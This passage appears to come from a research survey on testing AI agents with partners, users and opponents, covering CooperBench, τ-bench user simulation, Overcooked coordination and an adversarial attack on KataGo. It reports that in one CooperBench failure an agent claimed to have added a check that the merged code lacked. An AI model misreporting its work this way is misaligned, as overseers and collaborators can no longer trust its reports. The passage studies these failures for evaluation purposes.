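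Fewer studies compare simulation with real roads. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched real drives with simulated versions of the same scenes, 138 at intersections and 75 on curvy roads. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the middle of the lane, and it reached 0.995 for the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections.

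With a correlation that high, 138 real scenes and 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real scenes would have. The share of an estimate's variance that extra simulated data can remove is at most the square of the correlation. That limit is 99% for a correlation of 0.995 but only 18% for 0.43, the correlation Luo and colleagues found between nuPlan's open-loop and reactive tests for near-collisions at intersections.

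The road comparison used one driving system, which had also driven the recorded scenes. In the simulator, it would probably have stayed close to its recorded path, so the other cars' recorded behavior would still have been realistic. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a simulator would correctly rank a new planner that drives differently.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of one company's planner in simulation and in tests with real cars. The versions came out in the same order in both settings, on dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and on late braking (−0.84). The minus signs presumably mean that one measure counts successes and the other failures. With only six versions, the correlations are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for late braking runs from about −0.98 to −0.1. Still, this is direct evidence that a simulator can rank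 planners correctly, at least when they are closely related.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Driving research shows that testers can make versions of a benchmark that differ in how much the other agents react. *WorldOcc* (2026) scores each planner separately in recorded, normal and hostile traffic. Testers could do the same for a customer-service agent, with one customer whose messages come from an old transcript, one who follows a script and one who responds freely. If the agent's score changed a lot between versions, a company would know that the agent's performance depends on how the company's customers behave. The customer who responds freely would need the same kind of realism check as a simulated driver.

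Such checks are easier for driving, because there are vast recordings of what drivers do and most test runs last only seconds. Recordings also stay usable for longer in driving tests than in conversations. The 2026 challenge on the AlpaSim simulator still replays the other road users. *Argus* (2026) notes that the challenge keeps the tested car within four meters of the recorded path, because the simulated camera images are accurate only there. No similar limit keeps a conversation close to its transcript. If an agent asks a question that nobody asked in the original, the customer's next recorded message may already make no sense.

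## Working with other AI agents

AI agents that work together have to produce a joint result, which adds work that no solo test contains. This differs from driving in traffic, where other drivers mostly have to stay out of the tested car's way.

An agent that writes excellent code can still fail at any of the steps needed to work with another agent. Suppose one AI agent is changing how a photo-editing program saves images, while another is adding automatic backups to the same program. They have to agree on who does what, tell each other which code they are changing, and predict how the other's changes will affect their own. Each has to do what it agreed to do, because the other is relying on it. Then someone has to merge their changes into a working program.

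### Why the baseline matters

If two agents each finish their half of a job 70% of the time, and their results are independent, both halves succeed 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The joint score is 21 points below the individual score even without any coordination failure. With ten agents each doing one part, the joint score falls to about 3%.

But the agents' results may not be independent. If both agents find the same projects easy, they could both succeed as much as 70% of the time. If their failures overlap as little as possible, both will succeed 40% of the time. Individual scores alone are therefore not enough to work out how well a pair should do.

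A solo baseline, in which one agent does the whole job, solves most of this problem. If one agent completes both halves 49% of the time and two agents do so 30% of the time, splitting the job lowers the success rate by 19 percentage points. The comparison is still imperfect because the single agent has more to keep track of, and two agents may use twice as much computing power in total. A pair may beat the solo baseline because of those extra resources.

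### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test with a solo baseline. It has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. Each task consists of two new features for the same program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote combined solutions to confirm that the two features can work together. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged.

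Each agent gets a description of one feature and its own copy of the code. It can't see its partner's description or edits, but the two can message each other at any time. Each may take up to 100 actions. Software then merges their work, and a small language model resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in formatting. The pair passes only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

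Working in pairs, agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Pairing lowered the scores of two small Qwen models less, but their scores had less room to fall because they also did badly alone.

Messages did not significantly improve the success rate of any of the five models, even though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. Messages did reduce merge conflicts for most models. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not begin with one. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often.

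Two agents can avoid a merge conflict by agreeing on which lines each will edit, but their combined code can still fail if they haven't agreed on what it should do. In one case, a pair divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
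|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | One agent said where it would add some code, but its partner carried on as if that code would not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and reported that it had done so, but the merged program didn't contain it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

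The first two causes are harder to avoid when agents can't see each other's work. Agents in separate workspaces have to rely on claims they can't check, and Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may add to the problem by teaching models to distrust such claims.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature and the results were independent, the rate would be expected to fall only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The steeper fall suggests that coordination also became harder, but confirming this would require testing a single agent on the larger jobs.

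In *CoCoBench* (2026), a newer test in which agents plan physical tasks together, average success fell less, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%.

### Better tools for the same pairs

Human programmers rarely work in separate copies of a program with nothing but messages between them. Most use Git, a system for sharing and combining changes to code. In May 2026, the benchmark's own project, CooperBench (2026), published a new comparison using GPT-5.5. In one arrangement, two equal partners shared their code through Git. In another, called a team, one agent led and merged the work, and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad for passing code. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* adds the original messages-only arrangement on 50 tasks:

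| Arrangement | 50 tasks | Almost all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | not tested |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 56% | 51% |
| Team with a leader and shared tools | 62% | 61% |

When agents could only exchange messages, GPT-5.5 still succeeded about half as often as it did alone, much like the older models. The tools raised success rates. Sharing code brought pairs close to the solo baseline, and the team did better than one agent. The order of the middle two rows differs between the columns, and it reversed again in a repeat on 50 tasks, so small differences on that many tasks mean little.

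When the testers removed the scratchpad, the team passed only 15 of the 50 tasks, fewer than one agent alone. Without the task list, it passed 20. In 32% of cases, both agents in a pair using Git handed in identical code, often because each had copied the other's work and one feature had disappeared. The leader prevented this problem by producing a single merged version, but when a team failed, the merged code usually did not run.

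Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 tasks, one agent passed 26, two agents working together passed 13, and two agents working together with the Relic system passed 28. Relic has agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared part of the program. Once the group approves a rule, software enforces it, so the group no longer relies only on each agent to keep its commitments.

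Du and colleagues also judged 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks to be broken. If no agents could pass those tasks, scores of 25% for pairs and 50% for solo agents would rise to about 35% and 70% on the remaining tasks. Pairs would still succeed half as often as solo agents, but the gap would grow from 25 percentage points to about 35. Relic passed 79.1% of the remaining tasks, which is 57% of the original set if the broken tasks count as failures.

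These comparisons include no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have since been overtaken. They show that solo scores overstate how well these models work together when they can only exchange messages, and that the right tools can remove most or all of the gap between solo and joint performance.

### Working through other agents

Gaia2's Agent2Agent split tests a different kind of cooperation, in which other AI agents operate the phone's apps. To find a contact, for example, the main agent has to ask the contacts agent, which carries out the request and reports back. The app agents don't have plans of their own, so the main difficulty is dividing up the task and giving clear instructions.

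Froger and colleagues used the same model for the main agent and its helpers in their main results. The table compares those scores with each model's average on the five splits where it used the apps itself:

| Model | Uses the apps itself | Works through app agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 37.8% | 24.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0% | 20.4% |
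| Kimi-K2 | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3% | 9.2% |

On the Agent2Agent split, GPT-5 (high) fell from first to sixth among the 14 models and settings tested, behind the version of GPT-5 that reasons less. Slowness may be part of the reason, since every exchange with a helper takes time and GPT-5 (high) was already too slow for tasks with deadlines. The comparison is approximate because the split uses only some of the original scenarios.

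A more careful test varied the share of apps that agents controlled. As the share rose, Llama 4 Maverick made fewer errors when using tools and gained more from repeated attempts, but Claude 4 Sonnet did not succeed more often for the same amount of generated text. This may be because smaller subtasks help a model that struggles with long tasks, while a stronger model gains little and still has to exchange information with the other agents.

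Froger and colleagues also tested teams that mixed the two models. An all-Llama team scored 8.5%, and an all-Claude team scored 29.3%. Replacing only the main agent or only the helpers in the Llama team with Claude raised the score to 16.2% in one case and 18.3% in the other, but the paper's text and table differ on which was which. The results therefore don't show which role benefits more from a strong model.

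### Which tasks suit a team

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The other three kinds used a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so no team had the advantage of extra resources.

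The last two columns show how far the best and worst teams were above or below the solo score, as a percentage of that score:

| Benchmark | Solo score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
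| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, but some gains and losses were large. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. A coordinator then combines their findings.

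The steps in a PlanCraft task depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe took a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs used up the team's budget for no benefit.

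Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 56% alone on CooperBench, yet its two-agent team still did better. The two findings are compatible because that team had no shared budget. As models improve, they may gain little from splitting a fixed budget but still benefit from a second agent with its own resources.

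The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Du and colleagues studied much longer software projects, in which a single agent used about 3.4 million tokens. Although it had plenty of steps, it fully met only 8.2% of the groups of related requirements. An eight-agent team met 16.0% but used 13 times as many tokens. A team using Relic's rules met 19.8% with about twice as many tokens as the single agent.

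In Kim and colleagues' results, models that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to do better in every kind of team. A company could reasonably start with a model that does well alone, but it would still have to test whether its own task benefits from a team.

### Teams of thousands

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) cites it as an example of large-scale coordination, in which about 10,000 agents worked on the solution. Live Science reported that they took 88 hours. At that rate, one agent would need about 100 years of continuous work to do the same amount.

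Three agents did worse than two on CooperBench, but thousands of agents working together solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. This is strong evidence that AI agents can do difficult work in large groups.

Part of the explanation may be that the two jobs combine agents' results differently. A CooperBench pair succeeds only if both agents do. In a search for a proof, one good idea can be enough, and the group can discard thousands of failures. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of finding the key idea, at least one would find it more than 99% of the time, even without communicating. Agents working on a real proof also need to build on one another's results, but a computer can check each step, so they don't have to trust another agent's unsupported claim that it is correct.

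Without a comparison using the same total computing power, the result can't show how much the agents gained from cooperating and how much from making many attempts. This may not matter to a company with a similar problem, but it matters more for predicting how the agents would do on work where every part has to fit together.

### Skill with strangers

A developer who builds a whole team of agents can choose the models, give each a role and decide how they share their work. Many agents will have to coordinate without this preparation, such as when one has to arrange a delivery with another company's agent. The success of a designed team may show mainly that its developer solved the coordination problems in advance.

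In Relic, Du and colleagues gave rules from earlier projects to new agents with no memory of those projects. The new agents' software behaved correctly on 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. New agents can therefore benefit from a team's experience, but the test is partial because this system was designed to pass that experience on.

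Research on how AI agents work with unfamiliar partners has a longer history in games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve soup together. The agents they trained by self-play, or playing with copies of themselves, scored very well with those copies but much worse with a program that imitated human players.

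The copies had developed habits that only they shared. In one kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in the same direction around a central counter, and kept bumping into partners who went the other way. In another, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play with the agents. Agents trained with a model of human play did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in the simulation, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

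Self-play had worked well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected move can ruin the plan. Melting Pot, a set of multiplayer games that DeepMind released in 2021, made it standard to test trained agents alongside others that were not part of their training.

Later methods have trained agents with more varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the partners and the kitchens, and reports better coordination than earlier methods. It includes a test with 73 people. Language models have had mixed results. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), agents that used a language model to choose their next task during play did worse in most settings than agents trained by trial and error.

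### Newer models and unfamiliar partners

Chirra and colleagues report much better results from late 2026. They asked AI coding agents to each write a program that would play well with programs written by others. Each agent had up to two hours and could test its program only with copies of itself. The finished programs then played with ones that other agents had written separately.

These are average scores on the six kitchens of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game. Here, an unfamiliar partner is one that a separate run of the same method produced:

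| Method | With its own copy | With an unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 171 | −17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 147 | 118 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

A test that pairs each agent with copies of itself would rank agents trained through self-play above GPT-5.5, but those agents do far worse with unfamiliar partners. The two newest models lost only about 9 points each with unfamiliar partners, so the gap between the two kinds of test can be small.

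Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the best combination. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and also did well in two new ones. In one of the new kitchens, an agent trained by self-play scored 90 with a copy of itself and 31 with an unfamiliar partner, while Astra scored 74 and 66.

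Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on each other's hints, tests AI systems with a more independent partner. Its players have developed conventions about what hints mean, and volunteers have written a bot that follows them. Two copies of the bot score 21.1 together. Earlier AI methods scored above 24 with copies of themselves but between 4.0 and 5.6 with the bot. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with the bot, and 20.3 after the model read a description of the conventions.

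This is still easier than CooperBench because each game has fixed rules and few possible actions, and the programs can't encounter a new kind of task. The models may also have learned similar ideas about sensible play from similar training data, which would help them less with a partner built very differently. Chirra and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

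The goal given to the models also mattered. When asked only for the highest score with a copy, more capable models wrote programs that did better with copies but lost more with unfamiliar partners. A more capable model can find habits that work especially well with its own copies, so a developer who tests agents only in teams of their own copies may reward those habits without noticing.

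## Working with people

Most deployed AI systems work with people, who seldom provide everything the system needs to know at the start. Someone whose phone has lost its internet connection may call a support line and say only that the phone is broken. Later, the caller may mention being abroad, then ask for a cheaper plan, and accidentally turn on airplane mode while looking for another setting. The caller may also misread an instruction and say they followed it.

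In a single-agent benchmark, the agent usually gets the complete request at the start and carries out every step itself. Suppose instead that an agent guides a person through a six-step repair, and the person carries out each instruction correctly 95% of the time. Even if the instructions are perfect, the repair will succeed only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶) unless the agent notices the mistakes. It could catch many of them by asking what the screen shows after each step, but a single-agent benchmark doesn't measure this skill. People can also make up for an agent's weaknesses, as human players in Overcooked did by learning to work around their partners' habits.

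### Getting the request in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) isolated the effect of a model learning the details of a task late. The study took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, arithmetic, database queries and other skills, and divided each one into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay builds 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the other facts, at most one per message.

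Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each form, and their scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. GPT-4o's score on four of the six types of task fell from 93.0% to 59.1%. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces at once as a list.

The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's good runs (its 90th percentile) with its bad runs (its 10th percentile) on the same instruction. The good runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess missing details, propose a full answer too early, and keep building on it even after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it.

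Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it got the same facts as a list at the start. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong guesses, probably caused most of the remaining 14-point gap.

The models' ranking changed much less than their scores. On the five types of task that all 15 models attempted, the rank correlation between complete and divided instructions, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.90. Near the top, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4.1 by about 1 point with complete instructions and trailed it by about 4 with divided ones. Reversals were larger on single tasks. In writing commands for software tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 97.8% to 36.3%, while the open model Llama 3.3 70B dropped only from 95.0% to 71.0%. The overall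 ranking is therefore a less reliable guide for a company that needs a model for one kind of work.

Newer models still have the problem, though it has shrunk. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a later test by Laban's team. The drop was 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but lost 16.4 points, and GPT-4o lost 19.3.

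Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies hurt its later ones. They replayed finished conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, but scores for tool commands rose by 22.3 points and scores for code fell by 13.3. Earlier replies can contain useful work as well as mistakes, so deleting all of them is a crude fix.

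These simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones in some ways. They never change their minds or wander off the subject, and they always supply every fact by the end, so Laban and Hayashi expect larger drops in practice. On the other hand, many real users put most of what matters in their first message, but that may not help much, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the instruction came in just two pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) also found the effect outside the original tasks, in questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the system could look up documents.

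### Guiding someone who holds the controls

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a telephone company's support desk where the customer can act as well as talk. The agent can look up and change customers' accounts, and the customer has a simulated phone with 30 functions, half of which change the phone's state. To restore mobile data for a customer abroad, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and then get the customer to switch off airplane mode. A program checks at the end whether the phone works. Software combined small faults like these into 2,285 tasks, and the standard test uses 114 of them.

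Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent control of the phone. With a customer, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the tasks and o4-mini 42%, which the paper reports as "18%" and "25%" lower than without one. The differences are probably in percentage points, because the gap was 30 to 40 points on the shorter tasks.

Two other differences may have contributed to the gap. The agent working alone received a ticket that summarized the problem and stated what would count as success, so it didn't have to ask. The simulated customer also made mistakes, which made the task impossible in 3 of the 50 conversations that human reviewers checked. Long tasks were hard in both versions, and with a customer the success rate was close to zero when the solution took more than seven actions.

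The best models have since almost reached the maximum score. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. At 99.3%, a model fails fewer than one of the 114 tasks on average, so having to work through this simulated customer can lower its score by at most 0.7 points. The gap that Barres and colleagues measured in 2025 has therefore almost disappeared on their test. These scores are too close to rank the leading models, which may be one reason τ²-bench was an outlier in Louis Zhu's analysis of 12 benchmarks.

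Testers have moved to harder material. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, replaced the telephone tasks in its main index with a newer set about banking. Its current *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists no tests from the τ-bench family. Sierra, which develops these tests, added tasks that require the agent to find the relevant rules in a collection of documents. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of them. Even when agents received the right documents, the best result was about 40%, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

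Speech adds another source of misunderstanding. Sierra reports that voice agents do worse than text agents, especially with realistic background noise. If the agent mishears a name or an email address, it can't confirm who the caller is, and the rest of the task fails.

### A trial with the public

The best evidence about real people comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

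Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and listed the conditions that might be responsible. Bean and colleagues randomly gave participants one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or assigned them to a control group. Members of the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most of them searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The table also includes the models working alone and a version of the experiment with simulated patients:

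| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the people with models, which implies that the control group's success rate was up to about 48%. The four groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right action, and together they were right 43.0% of the time. Access to a model that almost always named a relevant condition when working alone therefore didn't help people on either measure, and may have made them worse at naming a condition.

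The transcripts show roughly where the models' knowledge was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, which is about 26 points below the models' results alone. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points.

Incomplete requests help explain the first loss. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

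The second loss comes partly from how the models presented their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' unsorted suggestions. A doctor would normally ask about the missing symptoms and say which possibility matters most.

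Exam questions poorly predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from a medical licensing test on the same conditions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of people using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The models working alone received the doctors' full description, which no patient would write. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache might answer questions more carefully than they did, or less carefully. The trial also took place in 2024, with models that are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help users or only do better alone.

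*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on series of questions that real patients had asked. GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third, while GPT-4o's went from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. However, later questions may be harder, and no patient had to act on the answers.

### How realistic simulated users are

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use language models to simulate users. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, medical models performed better with simulated patients than with real participants. The simulations also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. Their success rates were only weakly related to those of real participants for choosing an action, and unrelated for naming conditions. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and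 scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of real and simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used the 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. They first had 451 people play the user, with three different people attempting each task, and then had 31 language models play the user instead.

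The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose models as users it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. The messages show some of the reasons. These are the shares of messages with each feature, comparing people with GPT-4o in the role of the user:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
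| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Tries a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might write only that they need help with a return, while a simulated user tends to give a full name, email address and order number in the first message, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them. When something goes wrong, simulated users are less likely than people to complain and more likely to politely suggest another way forward.

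Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put agents in an "easy mode". But people can also lower an agent's score by not following the instructions they were given. A participant who returns the wrong item or accepts a different flight may be satisfied, but the agent still fails because scoring requires one exact result in the company's database. The study offers some support for this explanation. Agents scored 63.6% with people and lower with four models that their developers had trained specifically to imitate users or human behavior. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to these models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

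The participants' opinions also differed from the automatic scores. Of the conversations the program failed, they judged 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faulty tasks may account for some of this disagreement. Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for agents, lists problems in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The tasks had the same faults with people as with simulated users, so the faults can't easily explain the difference in scores between the two, but they make the exact scores less meaningful.

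Better models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Realism was scored from 0 to 100 by combining behavior, the agent's results and opinions of the service. The most realistic simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a description of real users' habits. Some features of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

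*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also compares real and simulated users on τ-bench, and calls the simulated ones unreliable substitutes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users follow the rules of their role. In one example, the simulated user gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. The most common failure of simulated users hardly affects the agent's score, so a tester who looks only at scores won't notice it.

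Zhou and colleagues tested many users with few agents, so their results can't show whether simulated users also change how agents rank. They suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Until testers do this, a high score on τ²-bench is good evidence that an agent can guide a cooperative simulated customer, but weaker evidence that it can guide an impatient or confused real one.

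### Colleagues and clients

Employees often have to ask other people what a task involves. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to include this. Its agents do office work in a simulated company and get some of the information they need from simulated colleagues. They can earn partial credit for intermediate steps, including asking a colleague for information. In a comparison of benchmarks, *ττ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes TheAgentCompany as requiring agents to gather requirements from both documents and people.

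In Shi and colleagues' test, ττ-bench ("hyper-tau-bench"), an AI agent plays a software developer whose client wants a customer-service agent. The developer gets the client's handbooks, emails, spreadsheets and call recordings, but on some tasks 20 to 25 of the requirements are known only to the client. The finished customer-service agent is then tested in conversations with simulated customers it has not encountered before. Those built by Claude Opus 5, the best developer, passed 23.9% of these conversations on average. Reference versions, which an expert wrote with a model's help and full knowledge of the requirements, passed 82.2%.

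The developers hardly spoke to the client. They asked at most four questions per task, and these conversations made up 0.3% of everything they did. One developer searched three times for a memo that stated a minimum deposit, decided the information was missing, and delivered the product without it. The client would have given the figure, $2,500, if asked. Another developer listed open questions in a planning file but never sent them.

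On tasks with a client, products scored 16% on average when the developer asked no questions and 50% when it asked four or more. The questions may not account for the whole difference, because a developer that asks more may also be more careful in other ways, and the tasks differ in difficulty. Failing to ask questions is also not the main reason for the low overall score. Claude Opus 5 averaged 72.8% on retail tasks and 5.9% on banking tasks. The banking documents contain about 25 times as many separate facts, and developers opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files on the largest banking tasks.

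This client is still much simpler than a real one. Shi and colleagues point out that it is a single language model with fixed requirements, whereas real projects involve several people who disagree and change what they want during the work. Every requirement in the test is also either in the documents or known to the client, while a developer in a real company may have to notice that nobody has decided on a requirement yet. The test also ends at delivery, before the client can see the product in use and ask for changes.

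## Facing opponents and competitors

An opponent is trying to make the agent fail, unlike most customers who cancel at an awkward moment. Opponents look for the situations the agent handles worst and try to bring them about, so its average performance is a poor predictor of how it will do against them.

### Measuring a weak point

Suppose a game-playing program loses only when one rare position comes up, which happens in 1% of ordinary games. It wins the other 99%, but an opponent who can force that position in nine games out of ten cuts its win rate to about 10%. Testing the program on ordinary games may not reveal this weakness. If the position came up in only one ordinary game in 10,000, a test of 1,000 games would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

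Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. In a game between two players with opposed interests, the exploitability of a policy π is:

Exploitability(π) = V* − V(π, β*)

V* is the result that perfect play guarantees, and β* is the best response to π, the opponent policy against which π does worst. In a game with even chances, V* is a win rate of 50%. A program that always loses to its best response therefore has an exploitability of 50 points, the highest possible, even if it wins 99% of ordinary games. Random play in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of zero.

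Nobody can calculate the best response in a game as large as Go, so researchers train an opponent against a frozen copy of the program. The opponent's success gives a minimum for the program's exploitability, since a better opponent may exist. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes such a test of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of Solly, but only about 0.25 against versions that had practised much longer against themselves. Practice can reduce exploitability, although a trained opponent's failure doesn't prove that no weakness remains.

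### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest measurement comes from Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker program on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker had no access to KataGo's internal settings, but it could check which moves KataGo's neural network favored in any position. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

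The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. The table shows how often the attacker won, depending on how many search steps KataGo took before each move:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
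|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps. Searching longer helps, but it isn't a practical defense because ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

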